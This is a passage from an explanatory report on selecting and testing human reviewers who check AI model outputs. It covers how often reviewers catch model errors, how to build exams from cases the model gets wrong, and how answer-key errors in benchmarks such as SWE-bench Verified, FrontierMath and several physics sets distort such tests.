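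The same test can compare a reviewer with a particular model. Alur and colleagues point out that the model's prediction can take the place of the nine facts, and the question is then whether the reviewer adds anything to that prediction. For cases with two options, the answer depends on q0 and q1 in a simple way. Take cases where the model gives the same answer with the same confidence. The reviewer disagrees with a share q0 of the model's wrong answers and with a share 1 − q1 of its right ones. If the two shares are equal, a disagreement tells you nothing about whether the model is wrong. If q0 is larger, a disagreement is a warning. The reviewer therefore adds useful information whenever:

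q0 + q1 > 100%

This is a low bar. Suppose the model calls 100 plans safe and is right about 85 of them. A reviewer with a q0 and a q1 of 60% objects to 9 of the 15 unsafe plans and 34 of the 85 safe ones. The objections are informative, because 21% of the plans the reviewer objects to are unsafe, compared with 10.5% of the rest. With enough cases, this reviewer would pass the test. But they are right on only 60% of the plans, and acting on every objection would fix 9 errors and create 34. That is worthwhile only if approving an unsafe plan is almost four times as bad as blocking a safe one.

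Reviewers A and B from the previous section would both pass, since their q0 and q1 add up to 125% and 140%. An employer can therefore use the test to reject candidates who add nothing, but not to choose between two who pass.

The test also needs many cases. Alur and colleagues tested the physicians together rather than one at a time. With 100 pairs of patients, only six pairs were informative and the result was inconclusive (p = 0.061), but 250 pairs gave clear evidence (p = 0.003). An individual reviewer might have to judge several hundred cases before the test could detect this kind of knowledge, though fewer would be needed if the reviewer's decisions were more evenly split.

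### How much individuals differ

Two people often disagree about a case that the model gets wrong. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently and a second person decides when they disagree. They used more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The second person was right only 47% of the time when the first person was right and the AI wrong, compared with 71% when the AI was right and the first person wrong.

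So when one person catches a model error, another person will miss it about half the time. An exam is only useful if some people are reliably better at catching errors, and this pattern doesn't establish that they are. The same pattern would appear if everyone were unsure and guessed, and then a new set of cases would favour different people.

Statistical models of exams can separate stable skill from luck. The usual approach, item response theory, assigns each person a skill level and each question a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the chance of a right answer. The chance is 50% when the two are equal and 73% when skill is one unit higher. In the simplest version each person has a single skill level, so an employer who scores an exam this way assumes that the more skilled of two people has the better chance on every question.

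*Do great minds think alike?* (Gor, Daumé and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Its model, CAIMIRA, scores each person or AI system on five skills. Each question has a difficulty for each skill and a weight for how much that skill counts, and the weights add up to one. The chance of a right answer depends on the weighted sum of the gaps between skill and difficulty. CAIMIRA learns to predict the weights and difficulties from the question's text, so it can also estimate them for questions that nobody has answered.

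An invented example shows how this allows a reversal. Player E has a skill of 1.5 on indirect clues and 0 on history, while player F has 0.5 on indirect clues and 1.5 on history. All difficulties are zero.

| Question | E's chance | F's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly indirect clues (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | 77% | 67% |
| Mostly history (weights 0.2 and 0.8) | 57% | 79% |
| Equal numbers of both | 67% | 73% |

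F scores higher than E on an exam with equal numbers of both kinds of question. But if a model fails mainly on the indirect questions, E is the better reviewer for it.

Gor and colleagues found that people and models have different profiles of this kind. They analyzed more than 300,000 answers that 155 players and about 70 AI systems gave to quiz questions. People did best on questions that describe a character or event indirectly, without names that would identify it. Large language models did best on questions about historical events, where the clues are more specific. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show where current models are weak. The quiz questions had also been public since 2011, so some models may have seen them in training.

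The study offers much less evidence about differences between individual players. Most had answered only a few dozen questions, and just five had answered more than 1,500. Gor and colleagues therefore merged players of similar skill into groups of five, ten or fifteen and treated each group as a single player, so only five of the 20 human "players" in the analysis were individuals. Merging removes some of the personal variation that an employer would want to find.

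Steyvers and colleagues had the same difficulty, with so few answers from each person that their model gave everyone the same parameters. But they did estimate a correlation of around 0.7 between two people labelling the same images, compared with 0.4 between a person and a neural network. On that task, replacing one person with another would change the pattern of errors much less than replacing a network with a person. However, most adults learn in similar ways to recognise a bear in a blurred photograph, and specialists may differ more from one another.

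A radiology study with more answers per person, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), covered 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how AI help affected a radiologist's performance. An employer who selects on such credentials therefore has little reason to expect to get the people who will benefit most from the AI.

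Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the same Collab-CXR data from an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and other researchers. This time the analysis covered all 227 available radiologists and added a second trait, calibration, measured as how close a radiologist's average confidence was to their accuracy. When comparing results on one patient, Martin scored each radiologist on their unaided answers for all the other patients. Otherwise, a radiologist who happened to do badly on a case without AI would look both less able and more helped by AI.

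Radiologists' average accuracy rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. Among equally calibrated radiologists, those who were one standard deviation more accurate on their own gained 0.69 points less from the AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. So two radiologists with the same exam score may gain different amounts from AI.

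These differences are small, and the link between calibration and improvement could be due to chance when the analysis uses a finer measure of calibration or a subset of 140 radiologists. More importantly, the gains come from both accepting right advice and resisting wrong advice, so a radiologist can gain a lot without ever catching one of the AI's errors.

Records from routine care raise a similar problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) links scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, to the AI's predictions and the radiologists' diagnoses. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported. Large differences between radiologists persisted, and women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to override the AI when it reported a clot. But a radiologist who often overrides the AI may be correcting its errors or replacing its right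 answers with wrong ones. Without a reliable diagnosis for each scan, we can't calculate q0 or q1 from the override rate.

### Whether the ranking changes

A direct test would score the same people on ordinary cases and on cases the model gets wrong, then compare the two rankings. None of these studies does that for individuals.

The closest evidence comes from Berger and colleagues, and it supports using the ordinary exam. In five of the ten datasets, the same people had judged the same cases with and without AI advice. They divided the people in each dataset into thirds by their accuracy without AI. This accuracy strongly predicted accuracy with AI advice, and it also predicted accuracy in the procedure where a second person breaks ties.

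The prediction for people with AI advice is less informative about q0 than it looks. Across the ten datasets the AI was right 77% of the time, so accuracy with advice depends mostly on cases where the AI was right. Reviewers A and B would both have fitted the result. With a model that accurate, A's overall accuracy would be 80% and B's 78%, even though B's accuracy on the model's errors is 25 points higher.

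People in these datasets also tended to stick with their first answer. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time. If people mostly ignore advice, their accuracy with it will resemble their accuracy without it. The prediction may be weaker in jobs where people defer more, as they seem to have done in the assisted conditions that Shi and colleagues tested.

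The results for tie-breakers are harder to dismiss. A tie-breaker's vote counts only when the first person and the AI disagree, and the AI was right in roughly 62% of those cases, close to the 60% in the example of routed cases, where B overtakes A. People with high ordinary scores still made good tie-breakers, which would be surprising if reversals like that of A and B were common. When the first person came from the middle third, a tie-breaker from the top third made the procedure 9.7 points more accurate than AI advice, while one from the bottom third made it 3.3 points less accurate.

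Still, Berger and colleagues sorted people by the same unaided answers that supplied the tie-breaking votes, so someone who guessed well on these cases would land in a higher third and also look like a better tie-breaker. An employer needs to predict performance on new cases, where the advantage would probably be smaller. Employers also often have to choose among several strong candidates, whose abilities differ less than those of the top and bottom thirds. Berger and colleagues did not report each third's results separately by whether the AI was right, so even this evidence can't establish how the thirds rank on q0.

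Breast screening provides a different argument against reversals. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI systems on cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram. An expert panel reviewed earlier mammograms from 729 women later diagnosed with cancer, and judged that the programme had missed a visible cancer in about a quarter of cases. The AI systems detected 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the cancers that screening had detected. They also did worse on lesions whose position two experienced radiologists marked differently.

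Cases that are hard for radiologists are therefore also harder for AI. If a single scale of difficulty explained all errors, as in the earlier example of one-dimensional knowledge, the ordinary exam would rank candidates correctly, at least if it had enough hard cases to separate good candidates from very good ones.

But many cancers in this study were hard for the radiologists and manageable for the AI systems, which still found about four in five of those the programme had missed. Every case was a cancer, so the study doesn't cover false alarms. Like the committee results, the comparison gives only the average overlap, not how much the overlap varies between radiologists.

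Martin's finding that less accurate radiologists gained more from AI isn't clear evidence for the other side. It implies that AI narrows the gap between radiologists, but not that it changes their order. A radiologist who is one standard deviation more accurate gains 0.69 points less, and so on average stays ahead as long as that standard deviation is larger than 0.69 points. The analysis also doesn't separate cases the AI got right from cases it got wrong.

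So nobody seems to have documented a reversal among real reviewers or ruled one out. Reversals are mathematically possible, and the studies of puzzles and chess suggest why they might happen, but the most relevant data on real tasks suggest that people with higher general ability also tend to do better on the model's errors. A low ordinary score is good evidence against hiring a candidate for work that includes many cases the model gets right. A small difference between two high scores is much weaker evidence, because a modest difference in how far the candidates' errors overlap with the model's could outweigh it.

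### Data that could settle the question

The main obstacle to testing individual reviewers is that each person must judge many cases the model gets wrong. Even measuring how much a whole group's errors overlap with the model's takes a lot of data. Amoei and colleagues give an example in which clinicians are wrong on 9.5% of cases and a model on 7.5%. They suggest that a hospital reject the model unless the hospital can show that both are wrong together no more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were unrelated. Even if the errors were unrelated, the model would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

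Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters, an average of 86 each. The model was wrong on about a third of the questions, so a typical rater may have judged about 30 questions that the model got wrong. That would be enough for a rough comparison across hundreds of people. But the judgements cover three conditions, with and without AI help, and Shi and colleagues have not released them. The quiz data that Gor and colleagues used are public, but they include only five people with long records.

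Collab-CXR looks like the best public source. It contains the AI's predictions and each radiologist's own. Most of the radiologists judged 15 possible findings for each of 30 patients without AI, or 450 findings each. If the AI was wrong on one finding in ten, each of these radiologists judged about 45 findings that the AI got wrong. A q0 of 40% would then have a standard error of about 7 points, and somewhat more in practice because findings on the same X-ray are related. This is too imprecise to choose between two radiologists whose q0 differs by 10 points. But with 227 radiologists, a researcher could estimate fairly well whether q0 tends to rise with ordinary accuracy.

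An ordinary score includes some cases the model got wrong, so the researcher should compute it from different patients than those used for q0, as Martin did when measuring improvement. Otherwise the same lucky answers would raise both scores and make the rankings look more similar than they are.

Chance variation in the estimates of q0 has the opposite effect, making the rankings look too different. Suppose radiologists' true q0 has a standard deviation of 12 points, as in the earlier table of correlations, and each estimate has a standard error of 7.3 points. Even if the true rankings were identical and the ordinary scores contained no error, the observed correlation would be only about 0.85. A correlation of 0.8 would therefore be little evidence of reversals, but a correlation of 0.3 would be hard to explain by chance alone and would be the first good evidence that ordinary exams pick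 the wrong people for this work.

The answer key would still limit the conclusion. In Collab-CXR, an answer counts as right if it agrees with the average judgement of five expert radiologists. If a radiologist correctly saw something that the panel and the AI both missed, the analysis would mark the radiologist wrong and the AI right.

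## Finding cases the model gets wrong and checking the answer key

To measure q0, an exam needs cases that the model gets wrong and reliable answers to them. Keeping every case where the model's answer differs from the answer key finds these cases, but it also picks up cases where the model is right and the key is wrong. In those cases, candidates who know the right answer lose marks.

A careful employer would work in this order:

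1. Define the cases that reviewers will receive under the planned routing.
2. Draw a random sample of those cases.
3. Run the deployed model many times on each one.
4. Estimate how often the model fails on each case.
5. Group the failures by type.
6. Have independent experts confirm the answers.

### Matching the cases to the routing

If a confidence rule will send cases to reviewers, the sample should come from cases below the confidence threshold. If reviewers will check everything, it should come from all cases. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, more than half of the model's errors were above the threshold. An exam should include these errors only if the reviewers will check every sentence, because reviewers who get only the routed sentences will never see them.

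Confident errors take more work to find because they are rarer. About two in five of the routed sentences contained a model error, compared with one in 13 of the rest. To collect 50 confident errors, an employer would need reliable answers for about 650 sentences. Using low-confidence errors for both jobs would take less work, but the skills may differ. Amoei and colleagues warn that a confidently stated wrong answer reads much like a correct one.

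They also suggest other reasons for sending a case to a reviewer, such as unsupported citations in the model's output, agreement with an unsafe premise, answers that vary between runs, or a rare or urgent condition. An organisation that uses these signals to route cases should sample the flagged cases, however confident the model is.

The model should also have the same information it will have at work. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI and a clinician diagnosed the same patients. In 58 sampled cases, the AI reproduced all the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second, but only 3% of the time when it answered first. If the model will answer first at work, records in which it answered second are a poor guide to its errors, since it may have copied some of the clinician's diagnoses.

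### Why one failed run is weak evidence

Language models often give different answers to the same question, so a single failure may be due to chance. Suppose a model fails 5% of the time on each of 900 easy cases and 60% of the time on each of 100 hard ones. Running it once on every case would produce about 45 failures on easy cases and 60 on hard ones, so over 40% of the failures would be on cases the model nearly always gets right. If the employer instead runs the model ten times on every case and keeps those with at least five failures, about 83 hard cases remain and almost no easy ones.

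Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, gave several models four attempts at each question. On 116 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that had passed an expert check, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 21.3% of its attempts, but it failed all four attempts on only 8.6% of questions. About 60% of its failed attempts were on questions it got right in another attempt. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of questions about the theory of solids and liquids, that share was about 84%.

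More runs give a more precise estimate of the failure rate. If the model fails on a case half the time, the estimate has a standard error of 16 percentage points with ten runs and 7 with 50, the number Jain and colleagues used. If the deployed system takes the most common of several answers, the employer should repeat that whole procedure instead of counting single runs.

The same runs can also supply the model's confidence, which, unlike its failure rate, doesn't require an answer key. If a model gives the same wrong answer 50 times, its failure rate on that case is 100%, but its confidence is as high as on an easy case. This case belongs in an exam for reviewers who check every case, but not in one for reviewers who see only low-confidence cases.

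Small changes in presentation can also make a model fail a case it would otherwise get right. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two experiment designs was sounder, and showed each pair in both orders. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time overall but picked the sounder design in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so it was right in one order and wrong in the other for about 46% of pairs. If the order varies in the actual work, it should also vary across the test runs.

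The test runs should also use the same task format as the job. When models scored each design separately instead of comparing two, their accuracy fell by 4 to 19 points. Whether a model got a pair right in one format was only weakly correlated with whether it got that pair right in the other (0.17 to 0.26). Cases that are hard for the model in one format may therefore be of little use for a job that uses the other.

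### Grouping failures by type

Ten errors with the same cause may test only one skill, so the employer needs to know what kinds of error the collection contains. Ansari and colleagues looked for patterns in 45 questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol gave at most one accepted answer in four attempts.

Sometimes the model did the physics correctly but answered a different question. In one case it found the three numbers it needed, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead of the numbers. At other times it overlooked a special case that the question allowed, or used a valid result where it didn't apply. For example, it treated the landing positions of a projectile's fragments as if the fragments had all landed at the same moment.

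A careful reader with modest knowledge of physics might catch the first kind of error. Catching the last kind requires knowing when a result holds. If an exam contained only one of these types, a candidate's score might not predict how well they catch the other. The employer should also separate errors by direction when their consequences differ, as with unsafe plans that the model approved and safe plans that it blocked.

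### Wrong keys among the apparent failures

Suppose that the key is wrong on 3% of 1,000 cases and that the model is right 90% of the time. The model fails on about 97 of the 970 cases where the key is right. On the other 30, the model's answer differs from the key unless it makes the same error. If it never does, the employer sees about 127 apparent failures, of which 30, or about 24%, are key errors.

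If the model is 97% accurate, it really fails on only about 29 of the 970 cases, but the 30 key errors remain. They now make up about 51% of the apparent failures. In general, if *w* is the share of wrong keys and *a* is the model's accuracy:

share of apparent failures with a wrong key = *w* ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *a*))

| Keys that are wrong | Model 90% accurate | Model 97% accurate | Model 99% accurate |
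|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 25% | 50% |
| 3% | 24% | 51% | 76% |
| 10% | 53% | 79% | 92% |

An answer key that was good enough for a weak model can be useless for a strong one, because once the model is as accurate as the key, about half of its apparent failures are errors in the key.

The formula assumes that the model is equally accurate whether or not the key is right, and that the model's wrong answers never match a wrong key. The second assumption fails if the model and whoever wrote the key made the same mistake. If the model's answer matched half of the wrong keys, the 51% would fall to about 34%. But the matching cases would stay in the collection as apparent successes, and the exam would penalise anyone who answered them correctly.

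Errors in the answer key can add noise and also reward people for being wrong. Suppose a task has two possible answers, the model is 97% accurate, and the key is wrong on 3% of cases. Exactly half of the apparent failures are then key errors, and on those any wrong answer matches the key. An excellent candidate might have a q0 of 80% and a q1 of 95%. This candidate scores 80% on the real failures but only 5% on the key errors, because the model was right on those cases and the candidate gets only 5% of such cases wrong. Their overall score is 42.5%, while someone who flips a coin gets 50%. Under these conditions, any candidate whose q1 is higher than their q0 will do worse than the coin.

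Keeping only the cases the model fails on every run makes this problem worse. It removes cases where the model failed by bad luck, but if the key is wrong, a right answer is marked wrong every time. In the first example there were 97 real failures and 30 key errors. Suppose that, as on Humanity's Last Exam, only 40% of failed attempts are on questions where the model fails all four times. If the employer keeps only cases with four apparent failures out of four, the real failures drop to about 39 but the 30 key errors stay, so key errors rise from 24% to 43% of the cases.

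### What audits of hard benchmarks found

AI developers test models on benchmarks, which are sets of problems with an answer key or an automatic grader. As models have improved, several organisations have checked whether the answers still marked wrong were actually wrong.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model must change the code to fix a reported bug, and it succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified any flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

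In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, although that name wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond the task described. In one of these problems, the original programmer had fixed three faults and the tests covered all three, but only one was in the description. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

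These flaws remained after a 2024 review in which three experts independently examined each of 1,699 problems to produce the set of 500. The later audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, so the flaw rate for the rest is unknown. Even if all the rest were sound, about 16% of the full set would be flawed.

The audit also shows how a model can match a wrong key. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible because of their flawed tests. In one of them, the tests required a detail that the description omitted, and the model recalled it from published release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions, evidently because they had seen them in training. Exam cases from public sources may therefore look easy only because the model has seen the answers.

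Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a similar problem in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems written and vetted by mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the figure at 42%. On 12 June, Epoch released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Epoch corrected or removed a smaller share of problems in the hardest tier (19 of 50, or 38%) than in the others (128 of 300, or 43%).

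Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the new version of FrontierMath but their ranking was similar. So even a very faulty answer key can rank candidates roughly correctly. However, a FrontierMath score covers all problems, including those that models solve, while a q0 score covers only apparent failures, where errors in the key are concentrated. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cites earlier research in which high error rates could lead people to choose the worse model.

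The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues gives the most extreme result. For four benchmarks, physicists examined every question on which all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts had been marked wrong in a separate set of runs. They attributed each failure to the benchmark (an unclear question or a wrong reference answer), to the grader (which had rejected a correct answer), or to the model.

| Benchmark | Benchmark's error | Grader's error | Model's error |
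|---|---|---|---|
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench (up to Olympiad level) | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics (advanced problems) | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics (undergraduate problems) | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 apparent failures (about 5%) were real. An exam built from these questions would have tested almost entirely whether candidates agreed with mistakes in the answer key.

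Cases that a model gets wrong don't always have a higher rate of answer-key errors, though. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) uses two independent relabellings of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, to check two benchmarks of images that are hard for models. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. In ImageNet-A, the figure was about 10%, no higher than the 11.1% for ImageNet as a whole. An employer therefore has to measure the error rate on the selected cases.

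### How to check the key

Experts should answer each case themselves before they see the key or the model's answer, because either could sway them. They should also receive some cases where the model and the key agree. These cases can reveal mistakes that the model and the key share, and they keep the experts from guessing that the key is suspect in every case.

Suppose an expert correctly judges whether a key is right in 90% of cases. Of the 127 apparent failures in the first example, the expert would keep about 87 of the 97 real ones and 3 of the 30 key errors, so the share of wrong keys would fall from 24% to about 3%. With the 97% accurate model, about 26 real failures and 3 key errors would remain, so 10% of the keys would still be wrong. An employer therefore has more need of a second or third expert when the model is better. These estimates are optimistic if experts tend to make the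 same mistakes as the person who wrote the key.

Other models can help find doubtful answer keys, but they miss many. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) describes a study of 87 pharmacology questions that flagged a question when two models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The reported rates imply that this method caught 6 of the 17 flawed questions and wrongly flagged 5 of the 70 sound ones. In another study, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 found only one of six wrong or missing answers in a set of dental questions. On ImageNet-A, two AI judges found wrong labels on only 4% of images, while human relabelling found them on 10%. Epoch's review had more success, with early AI-assisted flags covering about a third of the problems, compared with a final figure of 42%. It makes sense to send flagged cases to experts first, but unflagged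 cases still need checking.

If the experts find a fault, they can drop the case or repair it. Ansari and colleagues give an example from CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics. One question didn't specify which of two common conventions to use when calculating an energy, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. An expert fixed this by writing out the equation. On CMT-Benchmark, experts repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one.

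A repaired case may no longer be one the model gets wrong, so the employer has to run the model again after every repair. After the CMT-Benchmark corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. A repair can also change what a case tests. Moore and Diana describe a study in which GPT-4o revised 20 economics questions. Experts found 17 of the revised questions free of flaws, but only 14 still had the intended content.

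When candidates write their own answers, the employer must check the grading too. On one PHYBench question, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the automatic grader gave the model no credit, and it would also give none to a human candidate who wrote the same answer.

### Logged cases and the paired-error audit

Logs of past work are the most realistic source of cases the model gets wrong, provided the model hasn't changed since, because they contain its actual errors in roughly the proportions in which it makes them. But they don't provide a reliable answer key. If reviewers saw the model's answers, their final decisions may repeat its mistakes. And if the organisation routed only some cases to reviewers, the logs may contain no human judgement on the cases where the model was confident.

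Amoei and colleagues propose an overlap check for hospitals, called a paired-error audit, that would produce better records, but they have not yet carried it out. Clinicians first record a diagnosis and a plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both sets of answers against a standard it chose in advance. Each case goes into one of the four cells described earlier. The hospital reports the counts separately for different kinds of patient, then repeats the audit with clinicians who can see the model's answers.

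In the invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 80, only the model is wrong on 60, and both are wrong on 15. The clinician is therefore right on 60 of the model's 75 errors, which gives a q0 of 80%. The clinician's accuracy on the cases the model gets right, q1, is about 91%. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only about seven cases, so the observed 15 is 2.1 times as many as expected. With so few joint errors, though, their true rate could plausibly be from 0.9% to 2.5%.

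Wrong keys would distort this result too. When the clinician and the model both give the right answer and the key is wrong, the audit records a shared error. If 1% of the keys were wrong, and the clinicians and the model were as accurate on those cases as on the others, about eight of the 15 shared errors would be false. The hospital would then conclude that its clinicians share the model's errors much more often than they do.

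The 75 model errors could also supply cases for an exam. Using only the 60 that a clinician got right would remove the hardest cases and favor anyone who thinks like the clinicians in the audit, although those 60 are clearly possible to answer. To use the audit itself to select reviewers, the hospital would also have to record which clinician judged each case, because the pooled counts show only average performance.

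Logs and audits contain few examples of rare, serious errors. Amoei and colleagues calculate that if a serious outcome occurs in about 1% of cases, a hospital needs around 1,000 cases with confirmed answers to expect ten with that outcome. An employer may need to create cases to test for such errors.

### Cases that experts write

Experts can write cases about rare situations and keep them private, so that the model can't have seen them in training. They can also try many cases on the model and keep those it gets wrong. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of selection for some of its datasets. The datasets contain correct and flawed solutions to hard problems in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts marked the error in each flawed solution. An exam can use these notes to test whether a candidate found the real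 error or rejected the answer for a bad reason.

Selecting cases this way raises the problem of wrong answer keys again, because an expert's mistake looks the same as a case the model gets wrong. Experts wrote the questions in FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and both contained many errors. Experts may also write the kinds of cases they expect the model to get wrong. If the model actually fails by misreading long documents, a set of clever puzzles won't show which reviewers can catch those errors.

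### Planted errors

An employer can also insert a mistake into sound work. This seems to solve the problem of the answer key, because whoever inserted the mistake knows where it is. Ebadian and colleagues inserted mistakes into machine-learning experiments on a large scale to test whether AI models could judge research.

The researchers started with highly rated papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model extracted the facts about one experiment in each paper and wrote them up as a proposal. A model then planned a single methodological flaw and made the smallest edit that would introduce it. In a typical pair, the original and edited proposals were each about 1,050 words long and differed in 2% of the text. Automated checks removed pairs if, for example, the edit didn't change the experiment, the flaw was impossible to detect without the original paper, or the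 wording revealed the flaw. The researchers then removed pairs that were easy for some of the models, which left 1,858 pairs.

The most common flaw, in 20.5% of pairs, was a confounded comparison, where the experiment changes two things at once and can't show which one caused the result. In 2.8% of pairs, the method used information it shouldn't have had, such as the answers to the test questions. Among the models that answered every pair, Claude Opus 5 did best, picking the sound design in both orders 77.9% of the time. Models often identified the flaw but discounted it because the flawed design was more detailed, more open about its choices or closer to common practice. Reviewers who find the same features reassuring would do little to correct these mistakes.

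People with graduate training in machine learning checked the inserted flaws by reviewing 210 pairs. They first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and decided whether it was real and serious enough to matter.

| How many of three top models chose correctly in both orders | Pairs reviewed | Valid pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 66% |
| One | 43 | 74% |
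| Two | 47 | 94% |
| All three | 41 | 93% |

Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of all pairs are valid. But if an employer kept only the pairs that all three models got wrong, about a third would be invalid. For most of the rejected pairs, the reviewer agreed that the edit had changed the method but saw it as a reasonable alternative, a trade-off, or a concern that depended on unstated assumptions. A candidate who agreed with the reviewer might be right and the answer key wrong. Only one person reviewed each pair, so the validity figures are uncertain.

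Planted errors make explanations easy to score. A candidate who guesses will pick the sound design from a pair half the time, but is unlikely to name the hidden flaw. Ebadian and colleagues used a similar check on models that chose correctly when the two options were shown in one order but not the other. Among the more capable models, over 86% of the explanations for the correct choice identified the flaw.

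The greatest weakness of planted errors is that the deployed model may not make them. Ebadian and colleagues tested whether models notice flaws in other people's designs, not whether they introduce such flaws into their own. If the model will review research proposals, an employer can run it on the planted flaws and keep the ones it misses, once someone has confirmed they are real flaws. If the model will write proposals for people to check, the employer should plant errors like those in its logs. Real proposals may also have several weaknesses at once, and they don't come with a sound version for comparison.

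Candidates who know that every case contains a mistake will look harder for it than they would at work. In the same study, two models found more of the flaws when the researchers told them that one of the designs was faulty. The exam therefore also needs cases without mistakes, which are needed anyway to measure q1.

Logged cases are best for common errors, because they show how the model fails in practice. Written cases are useful for rare situations, and planted errors are useful for known types of failure with too few logged examples. The employer should record the source of each case, because a candidate who is good only at finding planted errors may not be good at the job.

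### When experts do not agree on an answer

Some oversight tasks, such as judging which of two research ideas is more promising, have no agreed answer. On these tasks, calling the model wrong means only that it disagrees with some group of experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) shows how hard it is to get a usable answer key for this kind of task.

Baig and colleagues asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each group of proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. To see whether a preference was more than one person's opinion, Baig's team compared it with the preferences of the researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.

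Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But agreement reached 68% when researchers were strongly confident in their judgements after discussion. It rose to about 80% when the scores also differed by at least two points, although some of these figures come from few comparisons. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, and other researchers agreed with its answers 77% of the time.

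Even this key is quite uncertain. If one proposal in each pair was better and the experts made mistakes independently, 77% agreement would mean that each expert was right about 87% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the key on 60% of pairs. Under the same assumptions, the model would be right and the key wrong in about a fifth of its apparent failures. That share could be higher if the experts shared a mistaken preference, and the agreement rate would not show it.

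Keeping only clear cases also changes what the exam measures. A reviewer's job may consist largely of the close calls that Baig and colleagues filtered out, and a candidate who does well on clear cases may be no better than others at the close calls. An employer could ask about parts of the task that have a definite answer, such as whether a proposal contains a planted flaw. For other judgements, the employer could use past proposals whose results are known, as long as neither the candidates nor the model have seen those results. If neither option is possible, a high score shows that a candidate agrees with the panel, and the employer has to decide whether the panel's judgement is what the job needs.

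## Choosing the mix of items, their number and the scoring rule

Once an employer has cases with confirmed answers, it must decide how many exam items should be cases the model got right and how many should be cases it got wrong. A random sample of ordinary work contains too few of the model-wrong cases, which are the ones that measure q0. If the model errs on 10% of cases, an exam of 100 random items will contain about 10 model-wrong cases and could easily contain only six.

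### How many model-wrong items an exam needs

Reviewers A and B have a q0 of 30% and 55%. If each answers *n* model-wrong items, the gap between their scores will vary by chance, with a standard error of:

√((0.30 × 0.70 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ *n*) = √(0.4575 ÷ *n*)

With 10 items the standard error is 21.4 percentage points, so the true gap of 25 points is about 1.2 standard errors. A would outscore B on about 8% of such exams and tie with B on another 9%. With 60 items the standard error falls to 8.7 points, so the gap is about 2.9 standard errors and A would outscore B on roughly one exam in 500. A random sample of ordinary cases would need 600 items to include 60 that the model gets wrong.

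The same formula gives the number of items for any pair of candidates:

items needed = (standard errors wanted)² × (sum of the two variances) ÷ gap²

Each candidate's variance is q0 × (1 − q0). If the gap is two standard errors, the better candidate scores higher about 98% of the time.

| q0 of the two candidates | Gap | Items for two standard errors | Items for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 55% | 25 points | 30 | 66 |
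| 40% and 55% | 15 points | 87 | 195 |
| 40% and 50% | 10 points | 196 | 441 |
| 45% and 50% | 5 points | 796 | 1,791 |

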